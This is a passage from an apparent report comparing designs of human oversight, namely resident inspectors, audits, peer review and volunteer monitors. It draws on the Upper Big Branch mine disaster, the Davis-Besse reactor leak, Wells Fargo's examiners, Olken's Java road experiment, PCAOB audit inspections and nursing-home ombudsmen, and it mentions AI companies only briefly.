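| Enough methane had built up to explode | Installed one row of extra roof supports instead of two, so that a roof fall restricted the airflow | Probably, because inspectors visited that tunnel four times in the preceding months |
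| Coal dust spread the explosion through the mine | Left coal dust lying and applied too little rock dust, the powder that stops it burning | Yes, by sampling the dust and making the company treat it or stop work |

The internal review found no evidence that MSHA's failings caused the explosion. The Independent Assessment Panel agreed that the company was to blame, but thought the review understated what inspectors could have done. The company did not and could not hide the dust or the missing supports. The panel concluded that timely enforcement would have made the disaster less likely and might have prevented it.

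With a warning from the gate, people underground have time to redirect air or tidy one work area, but not to install a missing row of supports or treat dust throughout a mine. Even the official examination book contained hundreds of entries from the last four months showing how long hazards had gone uncorrected. Inspectors were entitled to read the book but did not use it effectively.

Several things made these signs easier to miss. The lead inspectors at the mine had between 13 and 52 months' experience at MSHA, and a trainee needs about two years to qualify fully. Inspectors may have to check several hundred items in one inspection, and the panel thought few people could fully succeed at such a job. It also thought inspectors' incentives might lead them, especially the inexperienced ones, to favour easily spotted violations over more dangerous ones that take time to uncover. MSHA's own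 experts had investigated a sudden release of methane at the mine in 2004 and recommended precautions. By 2009 the managers who knew about it had moved on, and the officials reviewing the ventilation plan had never heard of it. Inspectors who work at a site every day can also overlook visible damage, as they did at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio.

MSHA's *Corrective Action Plan* states that the agency had addressed all of the internal review's recommendations by the end of 2013. The panel had doubted that addressing them would be enough. Reviews of five earlier mining accidents had all criticised incomplete inspections and weak supervision of inspectors, and all had led to recommendations.

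### Making problems harder to hide

Even when a visit is unannounced, an organisation can prepare after the inspectors arrive. The law required inspectors to arrive at Upper Big Branch without notice, but the company prepared while they were getting underground. Similarly, only the first week of the unannounced inspection at Brook House was a surprise. To keep the advantage of surprise, inspectors have to reach the places they need to see before anyone can prepare them, for example by splitting up on arrival or controlling communications with the surface.

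After the disaster MSHA began "impact inspections", which sent teams of experienced staff to mines with poor records and gave operators less chance to act on a warning. MSHA says it had carried out 387 by the end of 2011 and found almost 7,700 violations, about 20 per visit. Because these inspections also differed from ordinary ones in the choice of mine and the size of the team, the figures do not show how much surprise contributed. The Italian bank inspections were also unexpected, but the researchers compared them with no inspection rather than with announced ones.

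There is a good reason for off-hours visits but less direct evidence. If a supervisor ignores the rules only at night, an inspector who always comes by day will miss it, however often they visit. The injury and banking studies do not compare visits at different times, so they cannot show how often timing matters. An inspectorate could find out cheaply by randomly assigning some visits to nights and weekends and comparing the findings with those from its other visits.

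The evidence for independent measurement is stronger. Under MSHA's procedures, inspectors were to judge the rock dust in some parts of a mine by eye, although studies had shown this to be unreliable. Samples would have given them a figure to compare with the legal minimum. In Gujarat, better information about pollution would have improved both the regulator's choice of which plants to inspect and its findings. An experiment there tested whether changing auditors' pay would make them report pollution readings more honestly.

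Measurement takes up inspectors' time, so the Independent Assessment Panel suggested that mines collect more of the data themselves, but warned that MSHA would have to make sure it was accurate. A company that leaves hazards out of its record book could also leave them out of the data it collects. Inspectors could let the company do most of the sampling and repeat a small share of it without warning. They would also need to watch how the company uses the rules that apply to the measurements. At Upper Big Branch, managers had avoided a stricter limit on harmful dust by replacing a mining machine, because MSHA treated the replacement as a new unit with the ordinary limit.

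Many miners knew about the warnings and some knew about the second set of books, so private interviews might have revealed both. Miners did describe the warnings and the threats to investigators after the explosion, but by then 29 of their colleagues were dead and the mine was under criminal investigation. It is hard to know what they would have told an inspector on an ordinary day. With a hotline, a frightened worker has to take the first step. An inspector who interviews everyone on a shift removes that burden and makes it harder for managers to work out who talked. But workers also have to believe that speaking up will make a difference, and those at Upper Big Branch had seen inspectors cite hundreds of violations without making the mine safe.

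## Does stationing inspectors on site help them see more?

At Upper Big Branch, guards radioed a warning whenever inspectors came to the gate. A resident inspector has an office inside the gate, so staff cannot prepare for each visit. An inspector who knows how a plant normally looks may also notice when it changes. But people who work side by side tend to trust each other, and a resident inspector may get used to a fault that would alarm a visiting inspector.

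### How resident inspection works

The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, first stationed inspectors at plants in 1974, as a trial, according to its *Resident Inspector Program*. Each plant now has at least two. The NRC says that on an ordinary day they visit the control room, read the operators' logbook and watch staff run the equipment. Specialists from regional offices also visit, for example to examine welds. The NRC plans for about 33 inspection procedures a year at each of 94 plants.

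Federal rules, which FindLaw reproduces, give resident inspectors "immediate unfettered access" equivalent to that of regular plant employees, once they have identified themselves and complied with the plant's security and radiation controls. The company provides the office, with 250 square feet as a guide, and the NRC supplies the furniture and communications equipment. The rules apply to any company licensed to run or build a plant, so the inspectors' access does not depend on a contract, unlike the DNFSB's access to contractors.

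No resident inspector can be an expert on every system in a plant, so each needs to know whom to ask. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders* reports a survey in which only 53 per cent of respondents felt they could easily find the right person at headquarters for technical help. Nineteen per cent did not think the NRC took proper account of people's expertise when assigning them to sites.

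The NRC may soon rely more on its resident inspectors. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* reports that staff want to retire eight of the 11 standard security inspection procedures and move their most important parts into two new ones. The staff expect this to reduce travel costs and use resident inspectors' flexibility, while security specialists keep the inspections that matter most for risk. In a chapter of its security inspection manual issued in July, the NRC (2026) tells regional offices to employ enough of these specialists, but only "within budget limitations". If specialists visit less often, security oversight will depend more on what resident inspectors can recognise themselves.

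### The hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

In early March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio were repairing a cracked tube in the lid of the reactor vessel. As they withdrew their equipment, the tube tipped over. More than six inches of steel should have held it in place, but acid had eaten a hole the size of a pineapple through the steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held back the reactor's water, and it was not designed to withstand the pressure. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) called this the most serious safety issue to confront the US commercial nuclear industry since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

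The water in this type of reactor contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. If one of the tubes through the lid cracks, water escapes, turns to steam and leaves the acid behind. The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, thought the acid on the lid came from leaking joints higher up and assumed that dry acid did little harm. Tests had shown that wet boric acid could eat away about four inches of steel a year, but few people at the NRC knew about the tests.

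There had been signs of a leak for more than three years. Between November 1998 and February 2002, staff had to clean acid off the air coolers in the reactor building 28 times while the plant was running. Filters in the radiation monitors normally lasted a month, but at times staff had to change them daily. In 1999 laboratory analysis found rust in the filters, which meant steel was corroding somewhere in the building. Resident inspectors discussed the leakage or its effects in five consecutive reports that year.

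In April 2000, during a refuelling shutdown, company staff found acid deposits on the lid. One of their reports described red-brown material, estimated the quantity at 15 gallons and included photographs. The senior resident inspector learned of the deposits but did not follow them up or tell his supervisor. He later remembered white crystals and was not sure which report he had read. He had inspected an acid-damaged valve at the plant the year before and thought well of the company's corrosion control programme, so he expected the company to deal with the problem.

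The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* concluded that the resident inspectors were uniquely placed to work out what was happening. Water had been leaking for years from a source nobody could find, and steel was rusting. Staff had found acid on the lid in three successive refuelling shutdowns. The company blamed leaking joints, but a 1999 inspection had found no leaks there. The residents knew most or all of this by the spring of 2000, but nobody connected these facts.

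Several other groups had also seen part of the problem.

| Who | What they had seen | Where detection failed |
|---|---|---|
| Resident inspectors | Years of leakage, rust in the filters, a report of acid on the lid | Recognising the sign, then reporting it |
| Their supervisor at the regional office | The same leakage and clogging, which he logged for about three years | Recognising the sign, because he found the company's explanations plausible |
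| A visiting NRC inspector | Tests on a weld at the edge of the lid, in the same week that the company filmed the acid | Looking in the right place, or recognising the sign |
| The plant's Nuclear Review Board | In 2001, that leaking reactor water was clogging the coolers | Looking in the right place, because it told staff only what they already knew |
| The company's quality auditors | Paperwork about cleaning the lid | Looking in the right place, because they viewed neither the lid nor the videos |
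| Third-party reviewers | A long history of leaks, and acid damage to the valve | Recognising the sign, because they did not connect the symptoms |

The auditors even praised the "aggressive cleaning" of the lid, although some of the acid remained. An industry group for owners of similar reactors had predicted in 1993 that leaks would leave visible deposits long before a lid became unsafe. But the group never checked whether its members followed its guidance on looking for these deposits.

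All of this was harder to see at the time, because the leakage stayed below the legal limit and the company's staff wrote thousands of problem reports a year. Davis-Besse mainly tests whether inspectors can recognise a problem, since they could read company documents that described the acid. But the company's managers had also avoided finding out how serious the problem was. Since at least 1996, they had restarted the reactor after each refuelling without evaluating the deposits left on the lid.

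### Residents who were spread thin

An inspector with an office at a plant may still spend little time near the reactor. The resident inspectors at Davis-Besse entered the reactor building seven times during each of the 1998 and 2000 refuellings. The NRC task force reported that resident inspectors at another plant went in 16 times during a single refuelling.

For about a year from November 1998, Davis-Besse had only one resident inspector, because the senior one had moved to another site and the NRC was slow to replace him. During that time, the coolers and filters began to clog badly. The NRC spent 1,422 hours inspecting the plant in 1999, compared with a regional average of 2,558 for plants with one reactor. The NRC's regional managers were busy with other plants that had been shut down for long periods over safety problems.

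GAO found that the NRC carried out fewer inspections of FirstEnergy and asked fewer questions because it saw the company as a "good performer". A good reputation can sustain itself, because an overseer that inspects less finds fewer problems.

Residents can still uncover problems that a company would have missed. In December 1998, staff at Davis-Besse found a leaking valve and planned to repair it without removing the surrounding insulation. A resident inspector questioned this, and when workers took the insulation off, they found a second, larger leak. The inspection report's summary praised the company and left out the inspector's part. His managers relied on such summaries to judge the plant, so a sign of poor maintenance reached them as praise for the company's work.

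The search that exposed the hole began after the Oconee plant in South Carolina found dangerous cracks in the same kind of tube in the spring of 2001. The NRC asked similar plants to check their tubes by the end of the year, but FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its next refuelling. The NRC prepared an order to shut the reactor down, then agreed to let it run until 16 February 2002. GAO's consultants later found that the risk estimate behind this decision was badly flawed. People at headquarters who could compare plants had started the search, but they also gave the company extra time.

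### Examiners at Wells Fargo

Employees of Wells Fargo, one of the largest US banks, opened accounts that customers had not asked for, and sometimes moved customers' money into them to make the accounts look genuine. The bank wanted to sell eight products to each household, and employees were under pressure to meet sales targets. In September 2016 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal supervisor of national banks, fined Wells Fargo $35 million. The OCC assigns permanent teams of examiners to the largest banks, and its team at Wells Fargo had by then known about complaints for more than six years.

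Many of the complaints came from the bank's own employees, through an internal hotline. In December 2009 an examiner read a hotline report listing 521 complaints about sales in the first nine months of that year, according to *Prior to 2015, OCC Missed Opportunities to Analyze and Address Inappropriate Sales* (2020), an audit by Treasury OIG, the inspector general responsible for the OCC. The OCC's *Lessons Learned Review of Supervision of Sales Practices at Wells Fargo* (2017) records that in January 2010 examiners asked the head of the bank's retail business about the cases, which by then numbered 700. She replied that the number was high because the bank encouraged valid complaints and investigated them. The OCC's reviewers found no evidence that the examiners had asked for an analysis or looked for the cause.

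Her answer was plausible, because a trusted hotline and widespread misconduct can both produce many complaints. The examiners could have told the two apart by checking the accounts behind some of the complaints. They reviewed 14 hotline cases in July 2010, but these covered all kinds of complaint, and the examiners were assessing how well the bank ran its hotline, which they judged satisfactory.

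The examiners planned to look more closely, but each time did less than they intended. In 2011 they replaced a planned 66-day review of pay for staff below executive level with a 20-day review of what the bank's internal auditors had covered. In 2013 they meant to test individual complaints, but ran short of staff and carried out only a "high-level" review. In January 2014 they told the bank they had found nothing in its pay scheme that would encourage aggressive selling. By then the *Los Angeles Times* had published two articles about employees who opened accounts without permission and forged signatures.

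The examiners told Treasury OIG why they had not acted sooner. They said they had concentrated on the areas they considered riskiest, and that banks do not fail because of deposit accounts. Many of their staff were busy with two earlier enforcement orders against the bank. They planned their work six to 18 months ahead, and senior officials had to approve any change. They also trusted the bank, whose managers' explanations seemed "reasonable and unrehearsed".

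This trust affected how they read the numbers. When managers said in January 2014 that the bank had dismissed 30 people, the examiners considered this insignificant in a workforce of about 200,000. In 2020, the OCC alleged in charges against former executives that the bank had been dismissing 1,000 to 2,000 people a year for sales misconduct, up to 1 per cent of the workforce. Wells Fargo also admitted that some of its leaders had obstructed examinations in 2015 by playing down the sales pressure and the scale of the problem. But the examiners had been receiving the hotline figures since at least early 2010, before this obstruction.

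The OCC did little better with tips it received directly. Between March 2012 and September 2016, its complaints office passed the team 14 whistleblower cases about sales practices. For eight of them, the OCC reviewers found no documents in the supervisors' filing system. No single office was responsible for following a case to the end.

The senior inspector at Davis-Besse saw a warning sign but did not recognise it, and the examiners at Wells Fargo asked the right question but accepted the answer. In both cases the overseers had access but relied on the organisation to explain what the evidence meant. An inspector who visited once every two years would probably have known even less, so these cases do not show that stationing overseers on site made oversight worse. Both cases are also famous because they went wrong, and nobody has a comparable record of the problems that on-site overseers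 caught early.

### What happens when an inspector gets to know a business

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2014) compares federal and state examiners, who take turns at many US banks and apply the same rules. It found that the federal examiners were stricter. Differences between banks are unlikely to explain this, because both groups examined the same banks. But the study can't isolate the effect of familiarity, because state examiners may also have fewer resources than federal ones or worry more about what a harsh rating would do to the local economy.

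Jin and Lee's *A Tale of Repetition* comes closer to testing the effect of familiarity itself. In Florida, inspectors who were new to a restaurant reported more violations than inspectors who had been there before. A returning inspector may have become friendly with the owner or stopped noticing a dirty corner, or the owner may have learned what that inspector cares about and fixed only those things. Changing the inspector would help in all three cases. However, a longer list of violations does not necessarily include the most dangerous one, and a new inspector needs much longer to learn a nuclear plant than a restaurant kitchen.

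The length of an inspector's posting therefore involves a trade-off. An inspector's knowledge of the site grows quickly at first and then levels off, while closeness to the staff may keep growing. The table illustrates this with invented figures. The second column gives the chance that an inspector recognises a hidden problem, and the third gives the chance that the inspector then presses the matter instead of accepting an excuse.

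| Year of posting | Recognises the problem | Presses the matter | Does both | Average for a posting that ends this year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 95% | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 50% | 90% | 45% | 37% |
| 3 | 60% | 82% | 49% | 41% |
| 4 | 65% | 73% | 47% | 43% |
| 5 | 68% | 64% | 44% | 43% |
| 6 | 70% | 55% | 39% | 42% |

The inspector is most effective in the third year, but moving them then would be too early because their successor starts again at 29 per cent. On these figures, the best posting lasts four or five years. At a simpler site, where a newcomer recognised 60 per cent of problems from the start, it would be best to change inspectors every year. A restaurant is probably closer to this simpler site, and a nuclear plant to the one in the table.

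### Rotation and other safeguards

Rotation has drawbacks that the table leaves out. At Davis-Besse a transfer left one inspector alone for about a year, just as the symptoms were getting worse. Departing staff also take knowledge with them, as happened with the methane precautions at Upper Big Branch. An agency can reduce both problems by appointing the successor before the old inspector leaves and by staggering postings so that at least one of the two residents knows the site well, but both measures require spare staff.

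Examining one issue across several companies brings in people with no ties to the site and lets them compare it with others. Such an examination led the NRC to request the checks that exposed the hole at Davis-Besse. But the examination has to reach a conclusion while it still matters. In November 2011 the OCC began a review of unfair practices that was meant to look for patterns in complaints. It sent Wells Fargo the results more than two years later, without any conclusions about those patterns. Comparison can also miss a problem common to many sites because it looks normal, as it did at Brook House.

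Cooling-off periods, which bar inspectors from working for a company for some time after overseeing it, make it harder for the company to reward leniency with a job, one of the bargains in the models of collusion. They do nothing about inspectors who have come to trust the staff, and such trust is enough to explain what happened at Davis-Besse and Well Fargo. They may also deter experienced people who expect to return to the industry from becoming inspectors. They are probably worth having where companies often hire their former inspectors, but they cannot replace rotation or outside checks.

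Supervisors can instead work from their own offices. British bank regulators tend to do this because most of what they need is in records that a bank can send them. It would work less well at a nuclear plant, where someone has to check the equipment in person for problems such as rust. The same choice arises with proposals to place resident examiners at AI companies.

Managers can also visit to check that their inspectors are still objective. NRC guidance asked the director or deputy director of the division in charge of a plant's resident inspectors to try to visit at least once every two years. None of that division's senior managers went to Davis-Besse between July 1999 and February 2002. A visiting manager would have needed to ask about long-running problems that had not become formal violations, since the leak was one of these. The NRC task force included new guidance on following up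 such problems among its 51 recommendations. Senior NRC officials endorsed all but two, according to NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*, but GAO found in 2004 that the agency had yet to carry out more than half of its planned actions.

The OCC made a similar change after the Wells Fargo scandal. Its examiners must now analyse complaints and whistleblower cases at each large bank at least once a year, and a single office tracks every whistleblower case. This makes it harder for examiners to leave a warning unexamined for years, whether or not they trust the bank. The change will work only if examiners check some complaints themselves, as the OCC's team at Wells Fargo had planned to do in 2013.

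## Has anyone compared the two designs on the same task?

Most of the overseers described so far worked alone or did different jobs, so their records cannot show which design would have found more on the same task. A fair comparison would take many similar organisations and randomly assign each to a board or an inspectorate, with similar budgets and powers. Someone else would then measure what each organisation had hidden, without relying on either overseer's reports. Nobody seems to have done this. Even at Brook House, which had both a board and an inspectorate, only the board was present during the months the inquiry examined.

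The nearest substitutes for a direct comparison are an experiment on road building in Indonesia, a change in how the United States oversees accounting firms, and studies of volunteers in American nursing homes.

### Auditors and villagers in Java

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reported a randomised experiment in 608 villages in Java, each of which was about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A national programme supported by a World Bank loan provided the money. A typical village received about $8,800 for infrastructure, more than its usual annual budget. An elected team of villagers bought the materials and hired the workers. Its members could steal by colluding with suppliers to exaggerate deliveries, or by charging the project for work their neighbours did for free.

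Before building began, Olken's team told villages in randomly chosen subdistricts that the government's audit agency would certainly audit their project. The other villages had about a 4 per cent chance of being audited. The auditors would check the accounts, inspect the road and read out their findings at a village meeting.

Olken also tried to involve more residents in the three public meetings at which the building team had to account for the money. Only 30 to 50 people normally came, mostly members of the village elite. Javanese villagers consider it rude to attend without an invitation, and the village head decided whom to invite. In about a third of the villages, Olken's team sent 300 or 500 invitations before each meeting. In another third, it also attached anonymous comment forms to the invitations, and a team member read out a summary of the replies.

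To find out how much money was missing, engineers dug ten holes at random points in each finished road and calculated how much material it contained. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken then compared the estimated cost with what the village claimed to have spent. Some sand is always lost during building, so he had four short test roads built to measure normal losses. The villagers did not know that the engineers were coming, and the engineers did not share their findings with the auditors. Few studies of oversight have such an independent measure of what people were hiding.

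On average, about 24 per cent of the spending was missing. The table shows how each change affected the missing share, in percentage points.

| Change | Main road costs | Unskilled labour | Materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making an audit certain | −8.5 | −7.7 | −7.8 |
| Sending more invitations | −2.1 | −18.7 | +1.4 |
| Sending invitations and comment forms | −2.2 | −9.9 | −2.8 |

Most of these estimates are too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The strongest are the 8.5-point effect of audits and the 18.7-point effect of invitations on labour costs. Each would arise by chance about 6 per cent of the time if the change had no effect. When Olken included smaller works such as culverts and retaining walls, the effect of audits was 9.1 points, which would arise by chance 3 per cent of the time.

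### Why certain audits did not stop the theft

Audits reduced the missing share from 27.7 to 19.2 per cent, a fall of about 30 per cent, although the chance of an audit had risen 25-fold. Weak evidence and small penalties probably limited the effect, as the inspection game would predict. The auditors reported faults in 90 per cent of the villages, but most were procedural lapses, such as missing receipts, which do not prove theft. Prosecutions of village officials were rare.

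Public embarrassment seems to have mattered more. Olken estimated that in audited villages whose head faced re-election within two years, only about 6 per cent of the spending was missing. Telling villages to expect an audit was also enough to change behaviour. Villages that auditors visited both during and after construction did not differ significantly from those they visited only afterwards, when the engineers had already taken their measurements.

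The auditors did not check who got the jobs. In audited villages, relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road, compared with an average of 30 per cent for all households. Officials may have switched from stealing to favouring their families, though Olken could not rule out that they hired relatives because they trusted them to work well. Managers facing any overseer with a fixed checklist could likewise move their misconduct to whatever the checklist leaves out.

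Even so, each audit reduced theft by about $468, more than the roughly $335 it cost. Olken warned that this was a single round of audits, and that villages might find it easier to bribe auditors they had come to know over several years.

### When residents made a difference

The invitations raised attendance by about 15 people per meeting, or roughly 40 per cent. They also made discussion of corruption-related problems more likely, though it was still uncommon. Even with comment forms, the chance that a meeting would take serious action, such as replacing a supplier or demanding money back, rose by only 1.5 percentage points.

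The main exception was wages. A worker who learned that the project had charged for his unpaid labour could demand the money for himself, whereas the whole village would share the benefit of stopping the theft of gravel. Knowledge does not seem to explain the difference, because villagers' suspicions matched inflated prices for materials better than they matched missing wages. The invitations also had less effect on wages where more of the workers came from other villages and so could not attend the meetings.

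The results also depended on who delivered the comment forms. When schoolchildren took them home, missing spending fell by between 5 and 9 percentage points, depending on how it was calculated. When neighbourhood heads handed them out, it did not fall, and the comments were more favourable. The heads had probably given the forms to people who supported the project. Custody visitors in England had a similar difficulty, because they reached detainees only through the police.

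The experiment covered public works watched by the people who would use them, not private firms watched by a standing board. The villagers had no training, no right to examine the accounts in private and no term of office. The auditors were also checking a road, which leaves physical evidence. The experiment is good evidence that a professional check can reduce hidden theft even where corruption is common, but we can learn little from it about how an experienced lay board with its own staff would have done.

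### Did the audits discourage the villagers?

Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalysed Olken's data and judged the villagers more favourably. Olken had mainly reported the average effect of participation across all villages, whereas they separated the villages that expected an audit from those that did not. The table gives the average share of spending that was missing, leaving out villages where neighbourhood heads distributed the invitations.

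| | No extra invitations | Invitations through schools, with or without comment forms |
|---|---|---|
| No audit announced | 30.3% | 21.2% |
| Audit announced | 19.2% | 20.1% |

Inviting villagers through schools reduced the missing share by about 9 points where there was no audit, almost as much as the 11 points from an audit alone, but made no difference where there was one. This is consistent with Olken's small average effect, because only about a quarter of the invited villages got their invitations through schools and had no audit announced. A 9-point fall in a quarter of villages averages out at a little over 2 points.

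Gonzalez and colleagues suggest villagers made less effort when they thought the auditors would do the job. People in villages without an audit were 27 per cent more likely to raise corruption-related problems at the meetings than people in audited villages. Gonzalez and colleagues also calculate that participation was almost three times as cost-effective as auditing when each was used alone.

The result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. It comes from a working paper that looked for a pattern in data collected for another purpose, and only about 100 villages had invitations through schools and no audit. If it is right, a government that adds an inspectorate to a lay board may get less than the sum of their separate effects, because the volunteers may relax. But the audit was certain to happen, which is an extreme case. Volunteers may have less reason to relax if inspectors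 come only every few years.

### From peer review to salaried inspectors

US firms that audit public companies have worked first under peer review and then under an inspectorate. Löhlein (2016), in *From peer review to PCAOB inspections*, reviewed 47 studies of the two systems. From 1977 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's own body, ran a voluntary scheme in which accounting firms reviewed each other at least every three years. It made reviews compulsory for its members in 1988. A Public Oversight Board, whose members came from outside the profession, oversaw the part of the scheme for firms that audited public companies.

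The reviewers were practising accountants. Like many members of expert boards, they knew the work well but earned their living in the industry they were checking.

Accounting frauds at Enron, WorldCom and other large companies then destroyed confidence in the scheme. Arthur Andersen had audited both Enron and WorldCom, and Deloitte & Touche had given Andersen a clean review at about the time of the scandals. In 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which employs its own inspectors. They make annual visits to firms with more than 100 public clients and visit smaller firms every three years. They examine a selection of each firm's audits and its system of quality control, much as the peer reviewers did.

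The PCAOB is as much an inspectorate as a board, and it has more power than the DNFSB. It sets auditing standards, inspects firms and penalises those that break the rules, according to the Revolving Door Project, a campaign group. A fee on public companies funds it. The Cato Institute, a think tank critical of the PCAOB, says the board oversees about 1,500 audit firms. The PCAOB's budget grew by 40 per cent between 2022 and 2025, but it adopted a 9 per cent smaller one for 2026.

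The change therefore replaced reviewers from the industry with full-time inspectors, and a professional body's scheme with one based in law. It did not compare a lay board with an inspectorate, because the Public Oversight Board had overseen the reviewers rather than doing the reviews itself.

### Which reports told people more?

Under peer review, firms could choose their own reviewers, and more than 90 per cent chose another accounting firm. Wallace (1991) found that the type of reviewer made no significant difference to the result, but later research that Löhlein reviewed found otherwise. Anantharaman (2012) found that firms that chose their reviewers received more favourable reports than those whose reviewers the AICPA appointed. Lennox and Pittman (2010) found that firms were more likely to change reviewer after a critical report. Reviewers who competed directly with the firm were harsher,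 perhaps because they were less inclined to be kind or wanted its clients.

Firms could also prepare for reviews. Russell and Armitage (2006) asked reviewed firms about loopholes in the scheme, and almost half said they had worked on the selected files before handing them over. A fifth had been able to choose which audit the reviewer would see, and most of these chose one unlikely to attract criticism.

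Inspectors have more independence but may know less about the work. In a survey by Houston and Stefaniak (2013), most partners at large firms thought that PCAOB inspectors understood their methods less well than the firms' own internal reviewers. The partners may be right, but those whose work inspectors have criticised are not neutral judges. Ragothaman (2012) found that inspectors reported more weaknesses in small firms' quality control than critical peer reviews had. The result depended on the choice of peer reviews, so it is weak evidence that inspectors found more.

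Hilary and Lennox (2005) found that audit firms gained clients after a clean peer review and lost them after a critical one, whereas Lennox and Pittman found no such link for PCAOB inspection reports. The form of the PCAOB's reports may partly explain the difference. The PCAOB gives firms no overall grade, and it publishes weaknesses in a firm's quality control only if the firm fails to correct them within a year. This gives the firm a reason to fix the weaknesses but keeps the information from clients in the meantime.

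Few people paid much attention to peer reviews either. In a survey by Woodlock and Claypool (2001), almost two-thirds of the audit committees did not consider them when recommending an auditor. Löhlein concluded that outsiders did not seem to find either system's reports very useful.

### Which system produced better audits?

Researchers cannot observe audit quality directly, so they use substitutes such as lawsuits, official sanctions and errors in the accounts. Rollins and Bremser (1997) found that firms that had undergone peer review were less likely than others to receive sanctions from the SEC. But O'Keefe and colleagues (1994) found no significant link between taking part in peer review and complying with auditing and accounting rules. Firms that volunteered for review may also have been better to begin with. Almost two-thirds of the firms that went through one version of the scheme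 called it more "cosmetic" than "substantial".

Löhlein found that the research as a whole linked both systems with better audits. Most studies looked at only one of them, so this does not establish which was better. In LSE Business Review's *Should auditors be reviewed by peers or should the state do it?* (2016), he added that nobody had yet shown whether government inspection reduced the risk of major scandals. He also reported that almost half of the small audit firms left the US market because of PCAOB inspections. If the weakest firms left, average quality would have risen even without any change at the remaining firms.

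Comparing audits before and after 2002 is also difficult because the same law introduced new standards and penalties, and the collapse of Enron had made investors, journalists and auditors more watchful.

*Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2015) partly avoids this difficulty by comparing companies at the same moment. The new oversight reached companies at different times, depending on when their financial year ended, who audited them and when inspectors reached that auditor, so the comparison removes much of the effect of the general change in mood. Gipper and colleagues found that investors responded more strongly to a company's earnings news after the oversight began, which suggests that they trusted the figures more.

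But investors can be wrong about whether figures are reliable. The study also cannot easily separate the effect of the inspectors from the effect of their enforcement powers, because the PCAOB could both inspect a firm and punish it. The finding therefore supports the new system as a whole more than salaried inspectors in particular.

### What went with better audits in other countries

Many other countries then set up their own audit oversight bodies, so researchers could look for the same effect elsewhere. Carson, Lamoreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Establishment of National Public Audit Oversight Boards*, used data from 2000 to 2019 to compare changes in audit quality in countries that had set up such a body with changes in countries that had not. They found some evidence that the new bodies improved audits, but the result depended on how they measured quality and designed the comparison.

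Three features seemed to matter: whether the body disclosed what its inspectors found, how strongly it could enforce the rules, and what type of oversight it used. Amsterdam Business School (2026), which employs one of the researchers, Ulrike Thuerheimer, calls these links "mixed but suggestive". Countries that set up bodies early tended to have strong public institutions and extensive media coverage of auditing, which could themselves improve audits. But these factors did not explain which features a country chose, so it is somewhat less likely that disclosure, for example, only appeared to help because well-governed countries preferred it.

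Inspectors give similar reasons. *Insights into auditor public oversight boards*, a survey of 170 inspectors in 20 countries, found that 80 per cent thought auditors responded to inspections to avoid criticism in the report, and 74 per cent thought they did so to reduce the risk of fines and other enforcement. Yet according to the same paper, most countries forbid the oversight body to publish its findings about individual audit firms.

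Most of the inspectors also thought their organisations had more authority than peer reviewers and a culture better suited to detecting faults. Because they had chosen to work as inspectors, they were likely to think well of inspection, so the researchers compared their answers with company accounts. They used the part of reported profit that depends on managers' judgement as a rough measure of audit quality. By this measure, audit quality improved more where inspectors said auditors had responded by testing more or by removing weaker partners from audits.

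Tampering continued under salaried inspectors. Only 8 per cent of the inspectors said that auditors never "fixed" closed files before an inspection, though another 48 per cent said it was rare. A third said that auditors never improperly obtained confidential information about coming inspections. Where inspectors reported more of these leaks, inspections had a weaker effect on audit quality. Guards at Upper Big Branch similarly used their radio to warn managers of inspections.

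### Volunteers who brief the inspectors

In American nursing homes, volunteer ombudsmen take up residents' complaints alongside state inspectors. Inspectors should find fewer problems in homes that volunteers visit if the volunteers mainly deter bad care, and more if they mainly expose it.

*The relationship between volunteer long-term care ombudsmen and regulatory nursing home actions* (Nelson, Huber and Walter, 1995) compared Oregon nursing homes with and without a volunteer ombudsman. Homes with a volunteer had more reports of abuse and more complaints that investigators upheld. Inspectors recorded more deficiencies there, and regulators imposed more sanctions. Studies from before 1987 had found the opposite. Congress required nursing homes to give ombudsmen access that year, which may explain the change, though the studies may also have differed in other ways. The paper's contact address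 is the Oregon ombudsman's own office, so the assessment was not fully independent.

Allen (2006), in *Long Term Care Ombudsman Volunteers*, reported a similar pattern for the 261 nursing homes in Connecticut, where 180 volunteers were working. Homes that had a volunteer in at least one of two years were significantly more likely to have a recorded deficiency. But Allen's figures are inconsistent. She states that 96 per cent of homes had a volunteer in at least one of the years, which would leave about ten without, yet she counts 39 homes with deficiencies and no volunteer. Her statistical result is therefore less reliable than her account of how the volunteers work.

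Connecticut's volunteers receive 30 hours of classroom training and spend at least five hours a week in one home. They may visit unannounced. The programme tells them in advance when inspectors are coming, and they must pass on any concerns before the inspection or when the inspectors arrive. They may also attend the meeting where the inspectors present their findings. They cannot accept payment from the nursing-home industry while they serve.

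This arrangement could help inspectors catch the lapses in basic care that they most often miss. A volunteer who visits every week may notice that a resident is losing weight or leaving meals untouched. The volunteer does not need to prove neglect, because the inspector has the legal right to examine the records.

More recorded deficiencies may not mean worse care. Suppose a home has ten problems and inspectors find half of them, so the record shows five. With a volunteer present, staff fix two of the problems, and the volunteer's information helps inspectors find three-quarters of the remaining eight. The record now shows six, although residents are better off. Volunteers could therefore deter and expose problems at the same time, as Allen suggests.

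Another possible explanation is that homes with more problems attract volunteers, for instance because residents' families ask for one, although Connecticut gave priority to homes that had no ombudsman. A volunteer's presence might also make inspectors more thorough, even if the volunteer tells them nothing new. Neither study assigned volunteers to homes at random, which would have helped to test the first explanation.

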